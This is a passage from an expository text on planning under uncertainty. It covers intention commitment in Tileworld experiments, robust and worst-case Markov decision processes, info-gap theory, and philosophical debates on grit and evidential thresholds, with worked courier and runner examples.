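The differences at the slowest and fastest rates were not statistically significant. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent usually has time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options and less time to consider them, so filtering becomes more useful. In a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so missing a good opportunity matters more. Pollack also found that raising commitment above a certain level did not help, and lowering it below a certain level did not hurt.

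Pollack never found commitment a disadvantage, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did better than their bold one in fast-changing worlds when planning took no time. Both results can hold if commitment helps mainly by saving thinking time, since Pollack's least committed agent lost time to thinking. But the worlds and agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning time.

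These experiments compared commitment strategies only with each other. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, wanted to know how much worse such agents did than an agent with the best possible policy. Each square of the grid may or may not contain a hole, so an n by n Tileworld has this many states:

n² × 2^(n²)

A 4 by 4 grid has about a million states, and a 7 by 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons could compute the best policy only for the smallest grids, so for larger ones they used approximations, such as considering only the three nearest holes. On a 7 by 7 grid, the best approximate policy did better than Schut's intention-based agent, even when the agent had a planning cost of 0. On a 20 by 20 grid, the intention-based agent did far better in slow worlds and was never worse, despite a planning cost of 2. It could use the whole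 grid, while one of the two approximate policies was limited to three squares in each direction.

Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude, so a better approximate policy might have outperformed the commitment strategy on the larger grid too. Still, their results suggest that a commitment strategy is most useful when the problem is too large for the agent to compute a good policy in advance.

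### Deliberating only when it is worth the time

Bold and cautious agents follow a fixed rule that a designer has chosen for them. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could work out for itself how committed to be as conditions changed. They adapted a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as another action the agent could take, with its own costs and benefits. The agent's default is the next step of its current plan. The net value of deliberating is:

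E[U(action chosen after deliberating)] − U(default action) − cost of the time

U is the utility of an action. The agent deliberates if the total is positive and otherwise carries on. Deliberation that leaves the plan unchanged takes time and has no benefit, so an ideal agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions and the benefit would outweigh the time spent.

The agent cannot know beforehand what deliberation will lead to, so it has to decide by the expected saving. Suppose the courier is again on its way to the ferry, and comparing the routes uses 3 units of charge. If there is a 0.3 chance of finding a route that saves 6 units, the expected saving is 1.8 units, which is less than the comparison uses, so the courier should keep going. If the chance were 0.6, the expected saving would be 3.6 units, and it should stop and compare.

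Estimating these quantities could itself take a lot of computation. Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld agent therefore uses a simple test. It continues towards its target hole if:

distance to the target < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes

The more holes have appeared since the agent last deliberated, the more likely it is that one of them is closer than its target. Suppose two have appeared and the target is five moves away. In a corner of the grid, where the average square is about 12.8 moves away, the right-hand side is 6.4, so the agent continues. Near the centre, where the average is about 6.7, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so the agent deliberates.

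When the planning cost was zero, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As the planning cost rose, its effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's. At a planning cost of 4, the two were about equally effective, but the adaptive agent took far fewer moves.

The adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer, which seems to be the opposite of what Bratman's argument recommends. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is making a slow plan, so it needs to replan sooner. But the agent in the Tileworld test responds to the extra holes that appear while it plans without subtracting the time that another plan would take, as the general rule requires. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent should reconsider more often when planning is slow.

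Schut and Wooldridge told the agent accurately how often holes appear and disappear, and kept these rates fixed during each run. They acknowledge that this may be a demanding assumption, and suggest that a future agent could learn the rates from experience. In later work with Parsons, they developed a version based on partially observable MDPs.

### Cariani's cheap comparisons

Cariani doubts that the Tileworld test estimates the value of deliberation, because it ignores how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. He thinks it is better described as a quick check of some noticeable features of the environment. His own proposal also relies on quick checks, but he wants a rule that works outside Tileworld too.

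Cariani first considers reopening deliberation whenever a new option is sufficiently more desirable overall than the current intention. This would suit many tasks, but working out how desirable an option is overall takes nearly as much effort as deliberating about it. A check that always predicted the result of deliberation correctly would make deliberation unnecessary. He concludes that the check has to take little effort and be imperfect.

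He therefore looks at the separate factors that make an option desirable, such as the value of a hole and its distance, and uses only those the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. A new option reopens deliberation if it is much better than the current intention on at least one of these factors:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is the option's score on factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. The agent compares the new option only with its current choice for the same decision. The courier, for example, compares a new route with its chosen route, not with its plan to recharge afterwards.

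Suppose the courier reconsiders its route whenever another would save more than 3 units of charge or more than 20 minutes. On its way to the ferry, it learns that the main road would now save 4 units, so it stops to compare the two. This takes more effort because it has to estimate the chance that the bridge is open, and it may still decide to continue to the ferry.

Pollack and Ringuette's override is a special case of this rule in which the only factor is points. Cariani's version can also include an agent's particular goals. For example, a small hole nearby might be enough for an agent trying to reach a target score as quickly as possible, but a rule based only on points would ignore it. Cariani suggests that an agent without an explicit list of factors behind its preferences could keep a rough model of those preferences and use it only to decide when to reconsider.

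One weakness is that the rule checks each factor separately. A route that saved 2 units of charge and 15 minutes would meet neither of the courier's thresholds, although it might be better overall than one that saved 4 units and no time. The designer also has to set a threshold for every factor, and Cariani gives no general method for this. He has not tested the rule in simulations, but considers it urgent to compare it with the alternatives.

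### Is it irrational to ignore a better option?

A critic could object that all these agents sometimes act irrationally. If the road is now better than the ferry, the courier has a good reason to take the road, and an earlier decision to take the ferry does not make the ferry any better. J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection in ethics when he used the term "rule-worship" for following a generally useful rule even when you can see that breaking it would do more good.

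Bratman accepts that an intention is not a reason for action in the way that desires and beliefs are. But he argues that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention. They rely on habits that determine which changes they notice and respond to, because anyone who regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate would get tangled up. Bratman judges these habits by how well they help the agent satisfy its rational desires in the long run. If a habit is good enough by that standard, it is reasonable for the agent to follow it and keep its intention, even when reconsidering would have been worthwhile.

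To avoid rule-worship, Bratman applies this defence only when the agent does not stop to deliberate. If the courier has compared the routes and found the road better, it cannot justify taking the ferry on the grounds that keeping to its plans usually works well. He contrasts his position with an unrestricted version suggested by Edward McClennen, but conjectures that the unrestricted version may suit the design of artificial agents better. A designer chooses rules for all the situations an agent will face, so has good reason to judge them by their overall results.

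This reply is convincing when deliberation takes a lot of time or computation, but much less so when it takes little. A courier that can compare three routes in a millisecond saves almost no time by refusing to. Cariani agrees that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task doesn't need a separate filter, but he thinks many ordinary and creative tasks, such as choosing when to change the subject of a conversation, are too open-ended for an agent to be in that position.

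Bratman's argument from coordination applies however fast the agent thinks. Even a courier with unlimited computing power has a reason to go to the ferry landing if the recipient is waiting there. But a Bayesian agent can include the recipient's wasted journey in its calculation, along with the time and effort of deliberating. Bratman and the Bayesian therefore agree that consequences matter, but differ over whether the agent should calculate them each time or rely on a habit that works well on average. Bratman's defence of persistence also differs from the one that writers on grit offer, since they are concerned with people who have considered the discouraging evidence and continue anyway.

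A habit that works well in one environment may work badly in another. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, when planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and worse in fast ones, and neither it nor the cautious agent could change its strategy when the world sped up. A courier that learned to ignore traffic reports in a quiet town might keep ignoring them in a busy city, where stopping to check them would often be worthwhile.

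## Choosing plans that work even if the predictions are wrong

An agent that doubts its own probabilities can use robust optimisation to compare its plans under every model it takes seriously.

Suppose a task has three stages, and a failure at any stage ends the attempt. The agent predicts that plan A will succeed at each stage with probability 0.90, but it has seldom used A and thinks the true probability could be as low as 0.40. It knows plan B better. It predicts that B will succeed at each stage with probability 0.80, and thinks the true probability could not be below 0.70.

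| Plan | Predicted chance per stage | Predicted chance over three stages | Lowest chance per stage | Lowest chance over three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

An agent that trusts its predictions should choose A. An agent that compares the worst cases should choose B.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy for an MDP can be very sensitive to its transition probabilities, which are often poor estimates. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, worked on the same problem. Their solution is to replace each probability distribution in the MDP with an ambiguity set, which contains all the distributions the agent treats as possible, without weighting them. The result is a robust MDP,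 and its Bellman equation is:

V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ P(s, a)} Σ p(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

P(s, a) is the ambiguity set for action a in state s. For each action, the agent finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected value. It then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. The equation for known probabilities is the same except that it has no minimum.

In the example, finishing is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the agent chooses between A and B at each stage. At the last stage, A is worth 0.4 in the worst case and B is worth 0.7, so the agent chooses B. Choosing B is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the worst case at the middle stage and 0.7 × 0.49 ≈ 0.34 at the first.

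Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude in their conference paper *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that robust planning requires practically no extra computation. Iyengar measured a larger difference, with robust value iteration taking about twice as long as ordinary value iteration for 500 states and nearly five times as long for 2,000.

Planning for the worst case also makes an agent give up sooner. Suppose, as before, that a delivery is worth 15 to the courier and the dispatcher gives it 6 for bringing the parcel back. If the courier trusts its predictions, plan A is worth 10.9 and it should set out. In the worst case, its best plan is worth only 5.1, so a max-min courier returns the parcel without trying. Iyengar also defines an optimistic value, which uses the best model in each set. If 0.90 is the highest possible figure for either plan, the optimistic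 value is 10.9. Whichever model is true, the courier should give up if returning the parcel is worth more than 10.9 and set out if it is worth less than 5.1. Between those values, the right choice depends on which model is true, but the max-min rule always gives up.

### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman equation relies on an assumption called rectangularity. The ambiguity set for the whole problem has to be a product of separate sets, so that the model for one state and action places no restriction on the others:

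P = P(s₁, a₁) × P(s₁, a₂) × P(s₂, a₁) × …

Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and then an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the worst model for it. With a rectangular set, nature can choose separately each time. In a weaker version, nature chooses separately for each state but must choose one model for all the actions in that state.

This assumption lets a planner deal with one state at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that without the assumption, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem.

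The disadvantage is that the agent may prepare for something that cannot happen. Suppose the courier can follow a towpath to the ferry. The towpath often floods when the river is high, and the ferry often stops when the river is low.

| River | Towpath is passable | Ferry is running | Courier gets across |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Low | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Rectangular worst case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

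The courier has a 0.45 chance of getting across whether the river is high or low. But a rectangular model allows the river to be high at the towpath and low at the ferry on the same morning. If another route had a known 0.40 chance of success, a max-min courier using this model would choose it, even though the towpath route is more likely to succeed in either state of the river.

*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) notes that making a set of models rectangular can never raise the worst-case value, because it only adds models to the set. Planners often accept the possible loss in value. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) considers sets learned from data, which may not be rectangular, and describes several ways to enlarge them so that a planner can solve the problem.

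Iyengar thinks rectangularity suits some problems better than others. By the time a driver returns to the same junction, the traffic may have changed, so it is reasonable to let nature choose again. Data packets return to the same point in a network much sooner, while conditions are probably still the same.

### Looking for a plan that is good enough

An agent can allow for errors in its models without choosing the plan with the best worst case. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for long-term policy questions. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in many scenarios, find the conditions under which it does badly, and revise it to cope with them. They don't need to agree beforehand on how likely each scenario is. They might compare plans by the share of scenarios in which each meets a minimum standard.

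Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also starts with a minimum standard. The analyst takes the best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the plan failed to meet the standard. If h measures the size of the error, the robustness of a plan is:

h* = the largest h for which the plan is good enough under every model within h of the estimate

In the example, let h be the size of the prediction error, where h = 1 lowers each plan's chance of success per stage from its predicted value to its lowest value. The chance per stage is then at worst 0.90 − 0.50h for A and 0.80 − 0.10h for B. If the agent needs a 0.3 chance of finishing all three stages, it needs about 0.67 at each. Plan A can tolerate an error of 0.46 and plan B an error of 1.31, so B is more robust. If the agent needs a 0.5 chance of finishing, it needs about 0.79 at each stage. The tolerable errors fall to 0.21 for A and 0.06 for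 B, so A is more robust. The agent should switch from B to A when the chance it needs of finishing rises above about 0.47.

A max-min agent would choose B in both cases, even though B's worst case does not meet the higher standard. Info-gap theory therefore suits an agent that knows what it needs, such as a courier whose customer will accept a late parcel but not a lost one. It is less useful when the central estimate is a wild guess. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised the theory for this reason, since h* depends on the nearest model in which the plan fails and is a poor guide to models further away.

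### Working on what many plans need

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment, suggests that someone working on a poorly understood problem should treat a plan as a prediction of how things might go, and not put all their effort into making that plan happen. He recommends making several plans, looking for bottlenecks that many of them share, and working on those first.

Wentworth's example is someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials. Nobody knows how to do it, and the first plans will probably fail. But under almost any plan, it would help to learn to make prototypes quickly, measure what happens inside them and reproduce odd results, so this work would still be useful after a particular design failed.

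Improving a part that several plans share can help more than improving one of the plans. Suppose an agent has three plans that all need the same part, which it has a 0.6 chance of getting to work. If the part works, each plan independently has a 0.5 chance of success. The chance that at least one plan succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 0.53. Raising one plan's chance from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the total to 0.57, while raising the shared part's chance from 0.6 to 0.9 increases it to 0.79.

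By starting with the shared part, the agent also learns early whether all three plans will fail, much as the courier did by checking the bridge.

Wentworth supports his advice with examples and his own experience. He changed his mind about what researchers should design an AI system to aim for, but says his research programme stayed much the same because he had chosen it to address bottlenecks shared by many plans. One person's account is weak evidence that this method works better than others. Wentworth accepts that following a single plan is probably fine when the steps are well known, as for someone who definitely wants to become a doctor.

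### Learning from failure

Choosing a robust plan may prevent some failures, but it doesn't help the agent decide what to conclude when one occurs. In a rectangular robust MDP with no deadline, the best policy allows for a faulty model but depends only on the current state, so the agent never uses past failures to work out which model is true. A courier that starts by trying a rusted latch will therefore keep trying it, just as it did with a fixed policy for known probabilities.

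Grand-Clément gives an example in which learning helps a great deal. In a version for the courier, a yard has two gates, one always unlocked and the other always locked. The courier does not know which is which and can try only one gate a day. If it has to follow the same rule every day, the best it can do in the worst case is to toss a coin each time, which gets it in on an average of 5 days out of 10. If it can use what it learns, it tosses a coin only on the first day, then uses the unlocked gate every day after that, and gets in on an average of 9.5 days out of 10.

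The advantage disappears if the courier adds a model to its set in which a random gate is unlocked each day. Under that model, yesterday's result doesn't help predict today's gate, and no policy gets the courier in on more than half the days. This model is now the worst case, so a max-min courier has no reason to learn. Grand-Clément shows more generally that if the set is rectangular and includes every mixture of its models, some policy that ignores the past is optimal in the worst case.

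One remedy is to make the set smaller as evidence comes in. Iyengar builds each set from the frequencies q that the agent has observed, and includes every distribution p that satisfies:

Σ p(s′) log [ p(s′) / q(s′) ] ≤ t

The limit t is inversely proportional to the number of observations. If an action has worked 80 times in 100, the 95 per cent set for its success probability runs from about 0.72 to 0.87. If it has worked 320 times in 400, the set runs from about 0.76 to 0.84.

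The agent could also start with a wide set of models and discard those that fit the evidence badly. Suppose it drops any model that made the results less than a tenth as likely as the best-fitting model did. If plan A succeeds at ten stages in a row, the lowest remaining estimate of its chance of success at each stage rises from 0.40 to 0.71, and a max-min agent would then prefer A to B. But that agent would have been using B, so it would never have seen those ten successes. If A instead fails three times in a row, the highest estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.72, but this makes no difference to a max-min agent because the lowest estimate, which it was already planning for, stays at 0.40.

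If plan B fails three times in a row, the agent should doubt its whole set of models, because the probability of that result was only 0.027 even under the most pessimistic one. Discarding models can't add one that the agent left out, so it has to build a new set.

Learning can also make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. Iyengar discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and reveals the exact colour later. Suppose the agent can bet on "blue or green" or on "red or green" and change its bet after the first announcement.

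Before the announcement, "blue or green" has a known chance of 2/3. The chance of "red or green" could be as low as 1/3, if there are no green balls, so a max-min agent bets on "blue or green". If the ball is green, both bets win. If it is not, the agent updates every model by Bayes' rule. The chance of blue could now be zero, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the agent switches to "red or green". Whatever the announcement, the agent gets the same result as if it had held "red or green" from the start, even though it rejected that bet as worse.

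A rectangular set removes this inconsistency. The agent then allows for an urn with no green balls at the first announcement and an urn with no blue balls at the second, as though someone had swapped the urns in between. The worst-case chance of "blue or green" falls to zero, so the agent treats that bet as worthless even though it knows the chance of winning is 2/3. The worst-case chance of "red or green" stays at 1/3, so the agent bets on "red or green" from the start and never switches.

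### Measuring how robust a plan is

An agent with data on how conditions vary can test a plan before using it. In *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues propose a method intended to reduce the need for replanning. They sample many possible starting states, simulate the plan from each one and count how often it reaches the goal. They then estimate a range for the true success rate with a Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely.

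Their introductory example is a car that has to travel about 100 units and stop. A fast plan takes 17 units of time and a slow one takes 25. Both work if the car's acceleration and drag are exactly as expected. The researchers varied both quantities at random and ran 1,000 simulations for each size of error.

| Largest error in acceleration and drag | Success rate of slow plan | Success rate of fast plan |
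|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The slow plan does better because the car stays below the speed at which drag begins, so a wrong estimate of drag matters less. But with errors of up to 10 per cent, both plans nearly always fail, so the agent should expect to correct its course on the way.

Percassi and colleagues also tested plans for traffic lights on a main road in Yorkshire, using sensor data from 90 weekday morning scenarios. Each plan had to get a certain number of vehicles along the road without overloading its exit. Success rates varied widely between plans. The researchers then worked out how large a shortfall they would have to allow for a plan to succeed 90 per cent of the time. The shortfall was usually about 5 per cent by their most probable estimate, and about 20 per cent by a conservative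 estimate that used the bottom of the range for the success rate. Part of the difference comes from the small sample. With 90 scenarios, 81 successes give a most probable rate of 90 per cent, but the bottom of the range reaches 90 per cent only with 87 successes.

The method covers uncertainty about the starting state, which can include fixed quantities such as drag, but not events during the plan, such as a lorry breaking down. It also measures how often a plan works under one distribution of conditions, so a plan with a high score may still have a terrible worst case.

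### Excess caution and arbitrary sets

Critics of worst-case planning say it gives too much weight to unlikely disasters. Suppose the agent in the first example thinks that either its predictions are right or both plans have their lowest probabilities of success. Plan A then has the higher overall chance of success if the probability of the second case is below about 0.44. An agent that thinks A's chance of success could be as low as 0.40 per stage, but probably isn't, should therefore choose A. Defenders can reply that an agent able to give such a probability does not need an ambiguity set. This reply is weak if the agent has even a rough idea of the probability, because the agent only needs to know whether it is above or below 0.44.

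Planning cautiously may not reduce rewards much when the predictions are right. Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent had to decide when to stop and collect a reward. With 95 per cent confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. The two policies differed in only a few states. The robust policy was bound to do better in the worst case because Iyengar had designed it for those same sets, but the size of the gain is informative. Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary.

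Another objection is that the choice of set is arbitrary. Plan B won the first comparison because the agent put A's lowest figure at 0.40. If the agent had put it at 0.71, A would have won. The usual answer is to derive the set from data. An earlier paper, also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses past observations to construct a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. If that level is 95 per cent, the policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case value with a probability of at least 0.95. Iyengar advises against some popular sets because they have no such statistical basis.

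Someone still has to choose the level of confidence, and it matters whether it applies to each set or to all of them together. If each of 20 independent sets has a 0.95 chance of containing the truth, there is only a 0.36 chance that they all do. An agent facing a new task has no records, so it has to choose its set by judgement, as Stone and colleagues did with the weights on their map. Giving a lowest plausible figure may be easier than giving a full set of probabilities, but the worst-case guarantee no longer holds if the true figure is lower.

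## Persisting when the evidence looks bad

An agent that plans for the worst case gives up sooner than one that trusts its predictions. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) defend persistence in people, arguing that someone pursuing a difficult long-term goal can reasonably stay confident after setbacks that would convince a bystander she would fail.

Talent, opportunity and luck explain much of why some people succeed where others fail. But even when these are equal, some people continue after a setback and others stop. Morton and Paul call this difference grit. Their examples of setbacks include a graduate student who receives repeated journal rejections and an athlete who keeps injuring her hamstring. Their account leaves out people who quit because they no longer value the goal.

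### Why a committed person may ask for more evidence

Morton and Paul observe that people often quit because they have lost confidence, not because they lack willpower. Willpower is the capacity to resist temptation, and most temptations pass. An athlete who skips a day of physiotherapy can start again the next day, but if she has concluded that she will never be fast enough, she has little reason to. They cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker on spatial reasoning tests, on which men usually do better than women. When everyone had to answer every question, the gap effectively disappeared, which suggests that it came from less confident people giving up on questions. But a short test is only indirect evidence about why people leave careers.

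Losing confidence after a setback can be sensible, because setbacks are evidence. Most successful novelists receive many rejections first, but far more people receive rejections and never succeed. For someone with other good options, even a moderate fall in the chance of success can make it irrational to continue. But most projects that take years go through periods when they look likely to fail, so someone who always switched to the most promising option would need a lot of luck to finish one.

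Morton and Paul use the term "evidential threshold" for how strong evidence has to be before it changes someone's belief. They think equally rational people can set this threshold at different levels, a position known as permissivism. Opponents hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one attitude. One argument for permissivism, which goes back to William James, is that everyone has to balance believing truths against avoiding errors, and more than one balance is reasonable. Morton and Paul think there is often room for disagreement about whether someone will succeed at a long project, because statistics about other people do not settle that person's case and the person may improve with work.

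If several thresholds of evidence are reasonable, practical considerations can favour one. A high threshold protects a committed person from premature despair, so she has a reason to adopt it. An observer has no such reason, and neither does the same person before she commits. For example, a student choosing between English, physics and political science might rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has chosen physics, she should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that she lacks the ability. Morton and Paul call this resistance to discouraging evidence epistemic resilience.

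The usefulness of grit justifies her habit of asking for more evidence, but they do not suggest that she should believe she will succeed because the belief would be useful. The evidence still has to justify that belief.

### Two thresholds for the same failures

Suppose a runner wants to qualify for a championship. In each race, she has a one in three chance of qualifying if she is good enough, and no chance otherwise. She and an observer both initially think there is a 0.8 chance that she is good enough. Each failed race is 1.5 times as likely if she isn't good enough as if she is.

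The observer revises his belief about the runner when the results since his last revision are at least twice as likely if she is not good enough as if she is, which takes two failed races. The runner waits until the results are at least ten times as likely, which takes six failed races.

| Failed races | Chance that she is good enough, by Bayes' rule | Observer's belief | Runner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
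| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The two disagree from the second failure to the fifth. After the sixth, the runner's confidence drops all at once and the two agree again. Morton and Paul expect a resilient person to revise her belief sharply downwards like this if the bad news continues.

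Until then, Morton and Paul want the runner to consider every race, keep track of the total and change her training in response. If she never looked at her times, she wouldn't know what to improve. She replans after each failure but is slow to abandon the goal. The philosopher Richard Holton, by contrast, has argued that people can reasonably ignore evidence that would change their minds if they considered it, much as Bratman argues that they can keep an intention without reconsidering it.

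A high threshold also makes a runner slow to respond to good news. Morton and Paul see little harm in this, because a runner who underestimates her chances will at worst train harder than she needs to, while an overconfident one may not train enough.

Resilience has a downside, which we can calculate for the runner. Suppose qualifying is worth the effort of six races. Her stopping threshold is then 0.5, so by Bayes' rule she should give up after four failures. If she waits until six, her overall chance of qualifying rises from 0.64 to 0.73, but she runs about 0.66 more races on average. The better chance is worth the effort of only 0.53 races, so she loses the effort of about a seventh of a race. Accepting this small loss protects her from giving up too early if she tends to read too much into a bad result, but it has no benefit if she already reads her results correctly or too hopefully.

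A strict Bayesian would reject both the runner's policy and the observer's, and follow the second column of the table. Morton and Paul reply that they are mainly concerned with ordinary beliefs about how likely success is, and that such evidence is seldom conclusive. The strength of the evidence is open to dispute. If the runner thought that someone good enough would qualify in only one race in five, Bayes' rule would put her probability of being good enough at 0.51 after six failures, instead of 0.26. But Morton and Paul want her commitment to make the difference, and committing herself to the championship gives her no evidence about how often good runners qualify.

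### Limits, and the case of severe scarcity

Morton and Paul hold that someone must accept compelling evidence that she will fail, however useful optimism might be. They do not say exactly how high a threshold can reasonably go, but they say that a new commitment cannot change how someone interprets the evidence she already has. An adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and always failed cannot make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner by resolving to have one, because her old times already meet even the higher threshold.

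Paul's later *Plan B* (2022) is similarly cautious. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, optimism can help people persevere, but someone with unfavourable evidence should be at most agnostic about whether she will succeed. On that view, the runner might stop expecting to fail without believing that she will probably qualify.

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul also argue that a high threshold may be irrational for people in severe poverty or facing serious discrimination. Their surroundings are often less predictable, so their first estimate of success may be less reliable. Failure can also harm them much more. If a student with little money stays in a class and fails it, he may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student could try again. The benefit of grit was the reason for the high threshold, so that reason disappears where grit does more harm than good.

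The psychologist Claude Steele reports an adviser's account of a difficult Princeton chemistry course required for medical school. Advisers suggested that struggling students drop the course and take it another way. Most white and Asian students did, but black students more often stayed and got low grades that damaged their chances. Morton and Paul also cite research linking sustained effort under severe social stress with high blood pressure and heart disease. They acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive, but they worry about schools teaching grit to disadvantaged pupils because much of the research showing its advantages involved better-off students.

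Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, disagrees with Morton and Paul about one kind of scarcity. Akratic agents act against their own better judgement, as some people with addictions do. Someone who has relapsed several times has a poor record, so by Morton and Paul's reasoning he should be quick to conclude that his next attempt will fail. Radoilska thinks this would make his condition worse, because akratic agents already give too much weight to evidence that they will fail. She argues that they are required to be resilient.

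This is persuasive for someone who would otherwise stop trying to recover, since he may have no good alternative. But confidence can be dangerous. In one of Radoilska's fictional cases, a man being treated for alcohol dependence is convinced that he will have no more trouble with alcohol. He stops his medication against his psychiatrist's advice so that he can enjoy his retirement party, and he relapses. He needed to stay confident that recovery was possible but take his record seriously when choosing how to pursue it.

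### Whether success is up to the agent

*No Grit without Freedom* (Marušić, 2022) compares the graduate student with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Suppose the student is about as likely to publish a paper as the gambler is to win the jackpot, and both refuse to take repeated failure as a sign that they can't succeed. The student may be reasonable, but the gambler seems thoroughly irrational. Marušić thinks this is because the student's efforts affect whether a journal accepts her paper, while the gambler can't affect the outcome once the coin is in the machine. Both have made a commitment, so commitment alone cannot explain the difference.

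An experiment on gambling supports his concern. In *Know when to fold'em*, Alaoui and Fons-Rosen (2021) compared people's stated plans for a game of luck with how they then played. Grittier people were more likely to keep playing beyond what they had planned. The experiment measured behaviour, not belief, but it suggests that people who persist when effort matters may also persist when it can't change the outcome.

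Marušić also objects to how Morton and Paul treat evidence from before and after a commitment. Suppose someone judges that her chances in physics are poor, then commits to it anyway. It would be irrational for her to raise her estimate just because she had committed. Morton and Paul avoid this by applying the higher threshold only to new evidence. But then, Marušić argues, the less she thought about the evidence beforehand, the more resilient their view allows her to be afterwards.

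Before her first race, the runner could have worked out the second column of the table and concluded that, after five failures, her chance of being good enough would be 0.35. If she did, and still believes it is 0.80 when those failures happen, she is contradicting her earlier judgement, though nothing has changed except that she has committed. A runner who never did the calculation would not be contradicting herself.

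Morton and Paul give a partial reply in their original article, which is that people starting a difficult project often cannot foresee which obstacles they will meet or what these will mean. This applies to a student with only a vague idea of what a doctorate involves, but not to a careful planner who considered the likely setbacks in advance. It seems odd that her care should leave her less entitled to persist.

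Marušić also doubts that a resilient person, as Morton and Paul describe her, could understand her own persistence as rational. They say her high threshold works in the background and that she cannot question it while reasoning about her chances. Suppose a careers adviser asks why she expects to succeed where many others have failed. The true answer would be that the threshold helps her keep going, but this is no evidence that she will succeed.

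He instead treats success as partly a practical question. To the extent that qualifying is up to her, the runner should ask what she is going to do and whether the goal is worth the difficulty, rather than calculate her chances as an outsider would. She can use a failed race to learn what to work on. On this view, she wouldn't need a different threshold after committing, since qualifying depends on her effort both before and after. If organisers allocated places by lottery, the view would give her no special reason for confidence.

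But the runner may not know how much is up to her. Morton and Paul raised this objection to Marušić's earlier work, arguing that when someone asks whether further effort will be enough, repeated failure is evidence that it will not. Marušić now allows for degrees of control and accepts that facts about the situation help determine them. The runner still has to estimate her degree of control from her results, so she again faces the question of how much weight to give each failure.

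### The same beliefs with a different attitude to risk

In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Rioux (2022) asks whether someone can persist without being more confident than an observer. In her example, Gabriel and Jules have each spent two years on a first novel, and the same six publishers have rejected both novels. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel keeps revising his book and sending it out. Rioux thinks both can be rational, because Gabriel gives more weight to how well things might go and Jules gives more weight to the chance of a reasonably good result.

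She uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which adds an attitude to risk to the usual probabilities and values. Suppose persevering has a ½ chance of leaving a writer very poor (outcome C), a ¼ chance of leaving him poor (B) and a ¼ chance of making him a successful novelist (A). If u is the value of an outcome, persevering is worth:

u(C) + r(½)[u(B) − u(C)] + r(¼)[u(A) − u(B)]

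Here r(p) is the weight he gives to a probability p. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is higher than p, he gives extra weight to the better outcomes.

Let C be worth 0, B worth 20 and A worth 100, and suppose either man can give up and take a job worth 40. If Jules uses ordinary expected value, persevering is worth 30 to him, so he should take the job. If Gabriel uses r(p) = √p, persevering is worth about 54 to him, so he should carry on. Further rejections can still change Gabriel's mind. If his chance of becoming a novelist falls while the chance of outcome C stays at ½, he should quit when it drops below about 0.10, compared with about 0.38 for Jules.

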